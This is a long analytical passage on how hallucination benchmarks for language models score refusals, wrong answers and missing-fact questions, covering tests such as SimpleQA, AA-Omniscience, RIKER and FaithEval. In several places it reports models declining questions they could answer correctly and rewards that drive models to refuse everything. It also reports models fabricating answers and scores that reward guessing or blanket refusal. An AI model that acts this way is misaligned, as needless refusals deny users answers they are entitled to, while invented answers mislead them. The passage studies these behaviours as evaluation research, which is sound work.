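The rate of hallucinations per question is 0.84 × 23.8% = 20% for Model A and 0.46 × 13.0% = 6% for Model B. A developer can lower this rate by making the model answer fewer questions or hallucinate in a smaller share of its answers, so the rate is hard to interpret without the answer rate. If Model A dropped answers at random until it attempted only 46 of the 100 questions, as Model B does, it would still hallucinate about 11 times. So about 9 of the 14 hallucinations separating the models come from Model B answering less, and the other 5 come from its answers being right more often.

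*KGHaluBench*, a closed-book test by Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), shows a similar effect. The test picks a random person, place or thing from the database Wikidata and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. Software first sorts each reply as a refusal, a hallucination, or "aligned", meaning it roughly matches a description of the subject. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 hallucinated at nearly the same rate on the questions they attempted, 7.69% and 8.20%. But GPT-5 mini declined 49.67% of the questions and GPT-5 only 10.07%. As a share of all questions, the hallucination rates are 3.9% and 7.4%, so GPT-5 mini seems to hallucinate about half as often, mainly because it answers far fewer questions.

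A model's refusals can also fall mostly on questions it would have answered wrongly. In the same test, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave aligned replies to 38.80% of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and declined 31.20%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.67% and declined 2.53%. If Gemma had dropped replies at random until it answered as few questions as Llama, its aligned share would have fallen to about 27%. Llama's share was as high as Gemma's actual share, which suggests that Llama mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, although the two models may also differ in what they know.

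The gap is narrower per attempt, with Llama at 43.64% and Gemma at 60.21%. Aligned replies are not necessarily correct. Robertson and colleagues checked the three requested facts in those replies and found that about half were wrong or missing for both models.

### The risk-coverage curve

A tester can measure how well a model separates questions it can answer from those it can't by varying how cautious it is. The model gives each answer a confidence score, and the tester keeps only answers that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate (coverage). If the confidence scores are informative, it also lowers the error rate on attempts (risk). Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

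If Model A's confidence scores were random, raising the threshold would discard right and wrong answers at the same rate, and the curve for its 84 answers would be a flat line at 23.8%. Model C is a point on that line. If the scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one, Model A could give all 64 right answers with no errors, and its risk would then rise to 13.5% at 74 answers and 23.8% at 84. Real curves usually lie between these two.

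Two models are easiest to compare at the same coverage. Model B has a 13.0% error rate at 46% coverage, well below the flat line. This could mean that it tends to decline the questions it would get wrong, or that it reads more accurately overall and declines at random. The tester would need Model B's results at other thresholds to tell which.

Şenol measured such a curve on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a closed-book test of common misconceptions. Before answering, each of 11 models listed the information it needed and rated its confidence in each item. It answered only if the average rating reached the threshold. The baseline was an ordinary prompt that asked the model to reason and then choose an option.

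| Threshold | Answer rate | Error rate on attempts | Wrong answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 100% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| 0.50 | 94.5% | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.80 | 93.7% | 11.2% | 10.5% |
| 0.90 | 87.6% | 10.3% | 8.9% |

Changing the threshold between 0.50 and 0.80 made little difference, probably because the models gave most items high ratings. At 0.90, wrong answers per question were 4.2 points below the baseline. Random refusals at the same answer rate would have cut them by 1.6 points, so a little over a third of the improvement came from answering less often. Some of the rest may have come from better answers rather than good judgement about when to refuse, because the method passes only the accepted information to the final step.

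At the 0.90 threshold, about 69% of the refusals replaced a right answer. Random refusals would have replaced right answers even more often, because the baseline got 87% of all questions right. When a model is usually right, most of its refusals will be unnecessary unless its confidence scores are very good.

### What a wrong answer should cost

A curve shows the available trade-offs, but to pick the best point on it, the tester has to decide how bad a hallucination is compared with a refusal. A simple rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −*k* for a hallucination. Model A then scores 64 − 20*k* and Model B scores 40 − 6*k*, so Model A leads until *k* reaches 24/14, or about 1.7.

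The same rule tells a model when to answer. Suppose it gives its answer a probability *p* of being right. Answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, and declining earns 0, so answering pays only if

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

If this threshold is *t*, rearranging gives *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A tester who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds *t* should set the penalty *k* to this value.

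| Answer only above | Penalty for a hallucination | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 64 | 40 | 32 |
| 50% | 1 | 44 | 34 | 22 |
| 63% | 1.7 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 75% | 3 | 4 | 22 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | −116 | −14 | −58 |

The crossover is at 63% because Model A attempts 38 more questions than Model B and gets 24 more right, and 24 is 63% of 38. The extra answers are worth having if a tenant would accept answers that are right 63% of the time, but probably not if a wrong answer about pets could cost the tenant the deposit.

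At a penalty of 9, both models score below 0, the score a model would get by declining every question. Model C beats Model A at this penalty because when answers lose points on average, giving fewer of them helps, whichever ones they are. Model B beats Model C at every penalty because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

A tester can get the same ranking without negative marks by giving partial credit for refusals. At a 75% threshold, a refusal would earn 0.75 points and a hallucination 0. Model A then scores 76, Model B 80.5 and Model C 75.5, which is the same order as with a penalty of 3.

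Declining an unanswerable question earns no points under any of these scores, although it is the correct reply. If it earned a full point, Model A would score 76 − 20*k* and Model B 58 − 6*k*, and they would tie at a lower *k*, about 1.3.

### How existing tests score refusals

SimpleQA, a closed-book test of 4,326 short factual questions, sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Several later tests borrow from it but combine the three counts differently.

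| Test and score | Credit for declining | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric, accuracy | None, the same as a wrong answer | 0% confidence |
| SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, F1 | Indirect, through fewer attempts | Half the model's current F1 |
| SimpleQA, suggested penalty score | 0, against −*k* for a wrong answer | *k*/(1 + *k*) confidence |
| CRAG | 0, against −1 for a wrong answer | 50% confidence |
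| AA-Omniscience, net score | 0, against −1 for a wrong answer | 50% confidence |
| KGHaluBench | 1 point, against up to 3 for an answer | More than one of three facts right |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempts, not the word-overlap score of the same name. A harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays close to the lower value. F1 equals twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of questions and attempts, so one more guess raises it whenever the guess's chance of being right exceeds half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 58% gains from any guess with a better than 29% chance, so F1 discourages only wild guesses. On the lease test, F1 is 70% for Model A, 55% for Model B and 45% for Model C.

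Accuracy, F1 and scoring with a penalty of 1 all rank Model A above Model B, although Model A hallucinates more than three times as often. Anyone who wants false answers to count for more than they do under those rules has to look at the separate counts.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, that uses accuracy as its main score but also reports F1, accuracy on attempted questions and a "hedging rate". The hedging rate is the share of questions not attempted, so it measures refusals rather than answers expressed with doubt. The grader can also mark a reply "unknown" if it can't determine whether the reply matches the reference answer.

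| Model | Accuracy | Declined | Accuracy on attempts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 77.6% | 77.0% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 58.2% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 64.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 49.6% | 24.2% |

o3 is 1.3 points more accurate than GPT-5. But subtracting right answers and refusals from 100% leaves about 41% for o3 and 31% for GPT-5, nearly all of them wrong answers. Because GPT-5 avoids about 10 points of error, it scores higher than o3 at any penalty per wrong answer above about 0.13. GPT-5 loses much less accuracy for each wrong answer it avoids than Model B does.

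Errors per question can't serve as the main score instead, because a model can lower that rate by declining to answer. GPT-5 mini answers about 16% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, but it declines two-thirds of the questions and gets half of the rest wrong.

A penalty doesn't fully solve this problem. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined all 6,000 questions would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. They call this rare in practice because every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. But a developer could still raise a weak model's score by training it to refuse.

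### Whether grading teaches models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that right-or-wrong grading helps hallucination persist. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who isn't sure should always guess, because only a guess can earn a point. The same is true of a model, however low its confidence. Under this grading, *k* in the formula above is 0, so the threshold for answering is also 0.

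They then looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit at all for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, could give some, though its grading guide might still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing hallucinations. Their conclusion is that another specialised hallucination test won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. They want those benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in each question, along with the matching penalty. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its own formula makes it 3.)

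*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up article in *Nature*, tested how the choice of score affects a method for reducing hallucinations. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice, and each model then checked whether its own two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it declined. The error figures below are approximate because they come from subtracting each model's net score from its accuracy.

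| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Error rate on attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 28%, 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 47%, 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 49%, 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 45%, 37% |

The check did more than make the models answer less often. With it, Gemini 3 Pro went from answering 99% of the questions to about 70%, but it still got 61% of all questions right. Refusing the same number at random would have left about 50% right. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a team choosing methods by accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it removed two-thirds of Gemini's errors.

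When the question stated how refusals and errors would count, the check improved every model's score, even with no penalty for errors. The no-penalty result is less impressive than it sounds, because Kalai and colleagues changed the method for that condition. When its two answers disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of declining.

Stating the rule also changed what the models did without the check. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question told it to make its best guess, so it had been declining some questions it could answer correctly. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero and would have scored higher by declining every question. They had been told the penalty for an error and still answered too often, which suggests that they overestimated their chances of being right.

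OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that better models won't solve the problem just by making fewer errors, because accuracy will never reach 100% while some real questions have no answer. This argument is especially strong for documents, since no model can find a pet rule in a lease that doesn't have one. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, since right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search fails to find the passage.

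The proof that guessing always beats refusing assumes that a refusal never earns credit, but some document tests count declining as correct when the answer is missing. In such a test, if *u* is the probability that the document lacks the answer, declining earns *u* on average and answering earns *p*, so a model should decline whenever *u* is larger than *p*. For example, a model that has found no pet clause and thinks there is a 70% chance that none exists should say so, even if errors carry no penalty. Adding enough unanswerable questions to a test therefore weakens the incentive to guess, while a test like RULER, which always includes the answer, does not weaken it at all.

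It is also hard to show that leaderboards cause models to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data and training methods, which is plausible, but they don't test whether changing the scores changes the models that developers release. The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which directly adjusts a model to earn a higher score, or reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding only correct answers often makes a model's confidence less accurate and increases wrong answers on other kinds of problem. Its remedy adds a Brier score to the reward, penalising the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome. A wrong answer receives a penalty of 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%.

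In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) study the same incentive in questions about supplied documents. They prove, under idealised assumptions, that training only for correct replies drives over-refusals to zero, while training only against hallucination drives a model to refuse answerable questions. The first result looks too strong for a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. They count declining an unanswerable question as correct, so a model that can't tell the two kinds apart will sometimes decline an answerable one. The second result is the more useful warning, because a developer who optimises only for a low hallucination rate can end up with something like Model C, or with a model that declines everything.

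Their own reward sets the penalty according to the model's initial performance. A correct reply earns the model's original hallucination rate, a hallucination loses its original rate of correct replies, and an over-refusal scores 0. For Model A, with 76 correct replies and 20 hallucinations, the penalty is 3.8 times the reward, so answering has a positive expected score only above 79% confidence. For a weaker model with 30 correct replies and 60 hallucinations, the penalty is half the reward and the threshold is 33%. The rule encourages weak models to attempt more answers and strong ones to be more careful. Combined with a check on each reasoning step, it lowered hallucination rates by an average of 4.7 points compared with earlier methods and raised correct replies by 1.6 points. Some of those extra correct replies may be appropriate refusals rather than better answers.

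Another practical objection, which the *Nature* article concedes, is that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A tenant, for example, just asks whether dogs are allowed. A model that declines at the right times when the prompt states a penalty may not do so when the prompt omits it, so a score obtained with stated rules is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues accept that hidden rules are more realistic but think stated ones are fairer, because developers can't agree on a penalty that nobody has specified. Testing a model with and without stated rules would show how much its behavior depends on them.

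Some leaderboards have begun to count refusals in their headline scores. Version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the "non-hallucination rate", according to Raschka in *aa intelligence index*. This penalises guessing, but it can also penalise a model for replacing a refusal with a right answer, because the hallucination rate divides wrong answers by all replies that are not right. Fable 5.2's record is roughly 79 right answers, 12 wrong answers and 9 other replies per 100 questions. If a model with that record turned one refusal into a right answer, the accuracy part of the index would rise by 0.10 points. Its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, which would lower the index by 0.14 points, for a net loss of about 0.04 points.

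## Synthetic documents and questions about facts they do not contain

One way to be certain that a document lacks an answer is to invent the facts first and write the document from them. Roig (2025) did this in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* with a benchmark called RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating). Some of its documents are leases, and one question asks for the pet deposit under a lease that has no pet clause.

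### From a database to a lease

RIKER's software first fills a database with invented names, addresses, amounts and dates. For each lease, the database records the parties, the terms, the optional clauses the lease will contain and the ones it will lack. The software then fills in templates to produce the documents, without using a language model to write any of the text, and varies the tone, the order of the sections and the standard wording.

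The other documents are sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, and all three types use the same invented people. An agent who closed a lease can also appear in a field report and an evaluation, so a question can require facts from several documents. If the software had generated each document independently, one department might have had three different managers.

The software then writes questions from the database at twelve levels.

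| Level | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L01 | Find a stated fact | The monthly rent |
| L02 | Make a small inference | The length of a lease, from its start and end dates |
| L03 | Find a fact in an optional section | The pet deposit, if there is one |
| L04 | Combine conditions within one document | The agent for a lease between two named parties with a given start date |
| L05 | Count across documents | How many leases a landlord has |
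| L06 | Add up or average | Total monthly rent across all leases |
| L07 | Compare | Which of two landlords has more leases |
| L08 | List | All of a landlord's tenants |
| L09 | Follow several steps | The latest end date among a landlord's leases |
| L10 | Apply a time period | How many leases were active in one quarter |
| L11 | Notice that a person or lease doesn't exist | The rent on a lease between two people who appear nowhere |
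| L12 | Notice that a detail is missing | The pet deposit for a lease with no pet clause |

The prompt contains all the documents, followed by a question that specifies the form of the answer, such as a bare number. A program compares the model's reply with the database, allowing for differences in number format or list order. The same reply therefore always gets the same score, and the scoring has none of the biases of a judge model. If the documents leak into training data, the tester can generate new ones.

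The L11 questions are about tenants who don't exist. Their names come from an unused part of the pool that supplied the real names, so they look just as plausible. The L12 question is about pet deposits. RIKER's results combine the two levels into one fabrication rate, so they don't show whether models invent pet deposits more often than rents for nonexistent tenants.

Roig calls any specific answer at L11 an unambiguous fabrication. Such an answer is certainly wrong, but the model may not have made it up. The model could have taken the rent from a real lease between people with similar names, and the score does not distinguish that mix-up from an invented figure.

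### What each reply earns

RIKER reports three scores for how closely a model sticks to the documents. Grounding is accuracy on L01–L04, fabrication is the error rate on L11 and L12, and faithfulness is accuracy on all six of those levels. Questions that span several documents have a separate score, because a wrong total may come from bad arithmetic.

| Reply | To a question at L01–L04 | To a question at L11 or L12 |
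|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Correct | Not possible |
| Wrong or invented answer | Error | Fabrication |
| Refusal | Error, unless the detail really is missing | Correct |
| Cut-off reply | Probably an error | Probably a fabrication |

Refusing an answerable question therefore lowers faithfulness exactly as much as answering it wrongly. Roig links faithfulness to the everyday business sense of hallucination, a confidently wrong answer when the right information was available. A refusal doesn't fit that definition, but the score can't distinguish a model that misreads a tenth of the leases from one that declines a tenth of the questions.

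The entries for cut-off replies are inferred. When a reply reaches the model's output limit, which is at least 25,000 tokens, the test software cuts it off and records that it did so. Roig attributes these cases to endless loops of text and reports how often they occur, but doesn't specify how they are scored. On the missing-fact questions, however, the rates for correct and fabricated replies add up to 100% for every model, so there is no third category for unfinished replies. How these replies are scored usually makes little difference, because most models looped on fewer than 0.5% of the missing-fact and single-document questions.

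### The March 2026 study

A second RIKER study, from March 2026, tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It processed 172 billion tokens in more than 4,000 runs, using context lengths of 32K, 128K and 200K tokens and four temperature settings. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.

The lowest fabrication rate at 32K was 1.19%, for GLM 4.5. Only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%, and the median model fabricated about a quarter of the time. At 200K, the lowest rate was 10.25%, for Qwen3 Next 80B. Each model's rate is its lowest across all the temperatures and types of hardware tested, and someone using the model wouldn't know the best setting in advance.

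Some models answer accurately when a document contains the fact asked about, but often make up an answer when it doesn't. Llama 3.1 70B had a grounding score of 89.95% at 32K but gave a specific answer to 53.04% of the questions about missing facts. GLM 4.5 Air had a similar grounding score, 91.07%, but fabricated answers to only 5.75% of those questions. The two models would score about the same on a test like RULER, in which every question has an answer in the text.

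The study suggests that resistance to fabrication comes from training rather than model size. GLM 4.5, GLM 4.5 Air and GLM 4.6 all fabricated less than 8% of the time at 32K, while Llama 3.1 did badly at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't compare the models' training methods.

The published faithfulness score in this study is the mean of grounding and 100 minus fabrication. For Llama 3.1 70B, that is (89.95 + 46.96)/2, or about 68.5. A model that answered "Unknown" to every question would have no grounding and no fabrication, so it would score 50, or slightly more because some L03 questions ask about missing details. Three of the 35 models scored lower than that.

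Under the same formula, the invented Models A and B from the previous section both get a faithfulness score of 70, although B gives far fewer false answers. Model A answers 80% of answerable questions correctly and fabricates answers to 40% of unanswerable ones, while Model B's rates are 50% and 10%. Model C, which is Model A with a random half of its answers replaced by refusals, scores 60.

The drop from 70 to 60 is to the formula's credit. If a model keeps a random share *r* of its answers and declines the rest, its score becomes

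faithfulness = 50 + *r* × (grounding − fabrication)/2

Random refusals therefore lower the score of any model whose grounding exceeds its fabrication. They help only the three models that scored below 50, whose fabrication exceeds their grounding.

Roig's first study weighted the parts differently, with about five single-document questions for every question about a missing fact. A model that declined every question would have scored only about 17, while Model A would have scored 77 and Model B 57. The two studies' scores are not comparable, even though both are called faithfulness.

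### Longer contexts

The lowest fabrication rates at 32K and 200K tokens, 1.19% and 10.25%, belong to different models, so the almost ninefold gap between them doesn't show how much fabrication rises with length. GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rate at 32K, can't take 200K tokens. Qwen3 Next, which had the lowest rate at 200K, rose by only about three percentage points between the two lengths.

| Best-case fabrication | 32K | 128K | 200K |
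|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |

Comparing each model with itself is fairer. Of the 26 models tested at both 32K and 128K, 19 fabricated more at 128K, and the median change was a rise of about 4 points. All 11 models tested at 200K fabricated more there than at 32K, by a median of about 10 points.

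GLM 4.6 is the extreme case. Its grounding also fell, from about 95% at 32K to 58% at 200K, so it was getting worse at using the documents in general, not just more willing to answer questions about missing facts. Loops can't explain the rise to 69.53%, because fewer than 5% of its replies at 200K reached the limit even at the worst temperature.

*ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about facts that never come up in conversations built from patients' health records. The right reply was always that the information was insufficient. Claude Sonnet gave that reply 92.6% of the time when it saw only the patient's last visit and 74.7% when it saw the full history. The other three models also declined less often with the full history, by 9 to 20 percentage points. With no record, Sonnet declined only 20.4% of the time, so it did best with some context but not the full history.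 Because none of the questions had an answer, they can't show whether the shorter record also made the models decline questions they should have answered.

*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) included both answerable and unanswerable questions. On the unanswerable ones, four models averaged 14.8% accuracy with the patient's full record and 33.5% when a search system passed on only the passages closest in meaning to the question. Part of that gain may have come from declining to answer more often, because search by meaning reached only 50.2% on answerable questions, compared with 63.1% for a hybrid method. But the hybrid method also reached 30.9% on unanswerable questions, so a model can fabricate less without losing many correct answers. The full-record average needs some caution because one model scored just 1.4% on two types of question with the full record, which looks more like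 a general breakdown than a tendency to fabricate.

### Less fabrication from worse readers

In the March study, Llama 3.1 8B's fabrication rate fell from 39.98% at 32K to 32.15% at 128K, and Granite 4.0 Small's fell from 43.06% to 34.44%, but both models' overall accuracy also dropped by about 10 points. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026), a report from the analyst firm Signal65, breaks the scores down by question type. Accuracy on single-document questions fell from 67.0% to 49.6% for Llama and from 66.6% to 48.5% for Granite.

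This pattern is what we would expect from a model that answers fewer questions. In Lewis's figures, Granite's fabrication fell by about a fifth, from 43.4% to 35.3%. If it had declined a random fifth of all the questions it used to answer, its single-document accuracy would have fallen to about 54%, which would account for roughly 12 of the 18 points it lost. RIKER doesn't report refusals of answerable questions separately, so the scores are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

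Llama's improvement may not be real. Its fabrication rate fell only slightly in Lewis's figures, from 40.0% to 38.1%, and rose in Roig's first study, from 62.5% to 71.3%. The March figures are for whichever temperature gave the best overall accuracy at each length, and that choice alone could have produced some of the improvement.

Llama 3.2 1B was the only one of the 26 models whose overall accuracy rose at 128K. The March study attributed this to noise, but the breakdown in Lewis gives a more specific explanation.

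| Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|
| Single documents | 15.1% | 13.5% |
| Several documents | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Missing facts | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Overall | 24.5% | 28.5% |

The model got worse at every task that required finding a fact. Its overall score rose only because it output "Unknown" more often when that was the correct answer, and each type of question counts for about a third of the total. A program that always printed "Unknown" would score about 33%, which is higher than the model's score at both lengths.

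### Temperature

At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely next token, and many developers use that setting for factual work. The March study compared a temperature of 0 with 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 in 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. A temperature above 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of them, and the study concluded that using 0 can increase hallucination for most models.

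That conclusion doesn't follow. Three of the four settings were above 0, so if temperature made no difference, one of those three would have had the lowest fabrication rate in about 67 of the 90 cases. Temperature 0 had the lowest rate in 42 cases, nearly twice as many as expected by chance. Even this isn't strong evidence for 0, because replies at that setting hardly vary between runs. Repeating the test therefore averages out less of the luck, so unusually good and unusually bad results are both more likely. The differences were also mostly small. Choosing the temperature to minimise fabrication, rather than to maximise overall accuracy, lowered GLM 4.5's fabrication rate at 32K from 1.88% to 1.19% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 53.04% to 49.50%.

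Temperature had a clearer effect on loops. At 128K, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14.05% of its replies at a temperature of 0 and 2.05% at 1.0. For GLM 4.7 at 200K, the figures were 2.59% and 0.05%. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely token, so it keeps repeating itself once repetition becomes the most likely continuation. Counting these unfinished replies as abstentions would therefore make a temperature of 0 look better than it is.

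### Newer models

The March study found no model with a fabrication rate below 10% at 200K. Lewis's June 2026 report has 18 of 54 entries below that rate at the same length, though it counts the same model with different settings as separate entries. Qwen3.5-397B fabricated answers to 0.3% of the questions about missing facts and GPT-5.4 to 0.7%, both when set to write out their reasoning before answering. Length also affected accuracy less on these questions than on others. Between 32K and 200K, accuracy fell by an average of 9.8% on questions about missing facts, compared with 25.6% on questions that span several documents.

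Turning reasoning on or off can change how often a model fabricates while hardly affecting how well it reads.

| At 32K | Grounding, reasoning off | Grounding, reasoning on | Fabrication, reasoning off | Fabrication, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 92.5% | 94.6% | 69.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 97.1% | 15.9% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.2% | 96.1% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 14.4% | 28.4% |

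Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning was the best of all 91 entries at reading single documents, yet it fabricated answers to more than a quarter of the questions about missing facts. Reasoning made it worse, while the other three improved a great deal. Because the underlying model is the same in each row, this is better evidence that reading and declining to answer are separate skills than any comparison between models from different developers.

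Lewis's list has no Claude or Gemini models. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* describes a test by the consultancy AIMultiple that includes them. Its staff took 14 real transcripts of companies' earnings calls and wrote 204 claims about figures that the transcripts never mention, such as the carbon emissions of the software company DocuSign. They checked that each topic was absent by searching for keywords and reviewing the results by hand. They placed each transcript among others in a context of 150,000 to a million tokens, depending on the model. Only the reply "not mentioned" earns credit.

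The scores were 98.1% for GPT-5.5, 96.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 33.3% for GPT-5.4 mini. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but its result isn't comparable because it searched the text with tools instead of reading it all in its context window.

These scores are only tentative evidence. The test has no answerable questions, so a model that always replied "not mentioned" would also score 100%. A reply of "no" gets no credit, on the grounds that the model must have hallucinated a different figure in the transcript, but "no" may mean only that the transcript doesn't support the claim. Dilmegani doesn't report how many of Opus's errors were "no" replies. Neither test includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

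### How far to trust the figures

RIKER's fabrication rates vary more between studies than its stability checks suggest. Roig measured fabrication at 128K twice, first with about 30 questions about missing facts and then with 600. The March study measured it again.

| Fabrication at 128K | First study, 30 questions | First study, 600 questions | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 7.9% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
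| Qwen3 Next 80B | 9.6% | 19.9% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.4% | 17.3% | 7.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 22.9% | 9.7% | 13.8% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 39.6% | 54.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.3% | 38.8% | 56.7% |

GLM 4.5 is always best, and Granite and Llama are always the two worst. The three in between change order, so a gap of 10 points between two models may mean little. The 54.5% for Granite also weakens the case that it fabricates less at 128K than at 32K.

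Small samples explain some of the variation. At 32K, the first study had only about 11 questions about missing facts, each asked eight times. It measured a fabrication rate of 40.9% for Qwen3 Next at that length, compared with 7.04% in March, and Roig suspected at the time that the small sample was responsible. But sample size can't explain why DeepSeek V3.1 went from 17.3% on 600 questions to 7.7%, since its rate differed by only 2 points between the four sets that made up the 600. The studies used different temperatures, and the software that runs a model can also affect its fabrication rate. The March study attributes DeepSeek's inflated rate at 32K on one type of hardware to that software.

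The first paper also contradicts itself in places. It gives GLM 4.6's overall accuracy at 200K as 34.3% in a table and 26.6% in the discussion. Roig discloses that generative AI drafted most of the text and made all the tables, which people then reviewed.

The three sets of results are not independent of each other. Roig, the first study's only author, works at Kamiwaza AI. Signal65 provided the hardware for the first two studies and produced the third with Kamiwaza. The method is simple and public, so another group could build its own version with fairly few resources. That would be more valuable than further runs by the same people.

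RIKER's documents have no scanning errors, don't contradict one another, and are all in English. Roig accepts this and claims only that a system which can't find known facts in clean synthetic documents will also fail on real ones. The documents are also short. The 32K context holds 110 of them and the 200K context 637, so each averages about 300 tokens, less than a page. RIKER therefore tests whether a model can find the right short document among many similar ones. It doesn't test whether a model can connect distant parts of a long document, such as a definition on page 3 of a real 200-page lease that changes the meaning of a clause on page 140.

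## Passages altered so that the right response is to decline

Researchers can also alter the evidence in a real passage by removing the answer, contradicting it or making the wording vague. RIKER's tenants are invented, so no model can have learned their rents in training. When the subject is real, a model may fill a gap in the passage from memory, and a test built on real passages can detect this.

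### Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0

SQuAD 2.0 changes the question instead of the passage. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid online workers to write up to five questions per Wikipedia paragraph that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph mentions, without naming it, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, and a careless reader would reply "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

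When people or software wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible answer. Unanswerable questions made by software were much easier to spot. Rajpurkar and colleagues made some by pairing questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and others by swapping names, numbers and words in existing questions. The best system scored at least 15 points higher on either kind than on the questions people wrote.

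A system scored 1 for declining an unanswerable question and 0 for answering it. About half of the test questions were unanswerable, so a program that always declined would have scored 48.9 on F1, the word-overlap measure. The best system of 2018 scored 66.3 and people scored 89.5. Each system estimated the probability that a question had no answer and declined if that probability exceeded a threshold. Rajpurkar and colleagues set the threshold to maximise F1, which penalises a false answer no more than a needless refusal.

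### FaithEval's three conditions

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested models on passages with three kinds of defect. The expected replies in this table follow the description in *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests that includes FaithEval.

| Condition | What the model reads | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Relevant details, but not the one the question needs | "Unknown" |
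| Inconsistent | Documents that support different answers | "Conflict" |
| Counterfactual | A claim that contradicts common knowledge, such as that wood is magnetic | The answer that follows from the passage |

*Thomson* (2026), which uses both conditions to test a model for legal work, reports 2,400 questions in the unanswerable condition and 1,500 in the inconsistent one. In one example, the question asks whether more people drove to work alone or carpooled in 2009. The passage gives the number who drove alone in 2009, but gives the number who carpooled only for 2015. A model that ignores the dates will compare the two numbers and produce a confident answer.

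The counterfactual condition measures a different skill, because the model has to give an answer that contradicts what it learned in training. A model that always replied "unknown" would get full marks on the unanswerable questions and none on the counterfactual ones. A single average over the three conditions would therefore be a poor measure of when a model declines.

Ming and colleagues found that even leading models often departed from the passage and that larger models were not necessarily better. Bang and colleagues add that models did especially badly on counterfactual passages, where they often answered from common knowledge instead. On unanswerable passages, models frequently gave wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. They also struggled with subtle contradictions.

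A program scores each reply by checking whether it contains the expected answer, so it could miss a correct refusal phrased in a way the tester hadn't listed.

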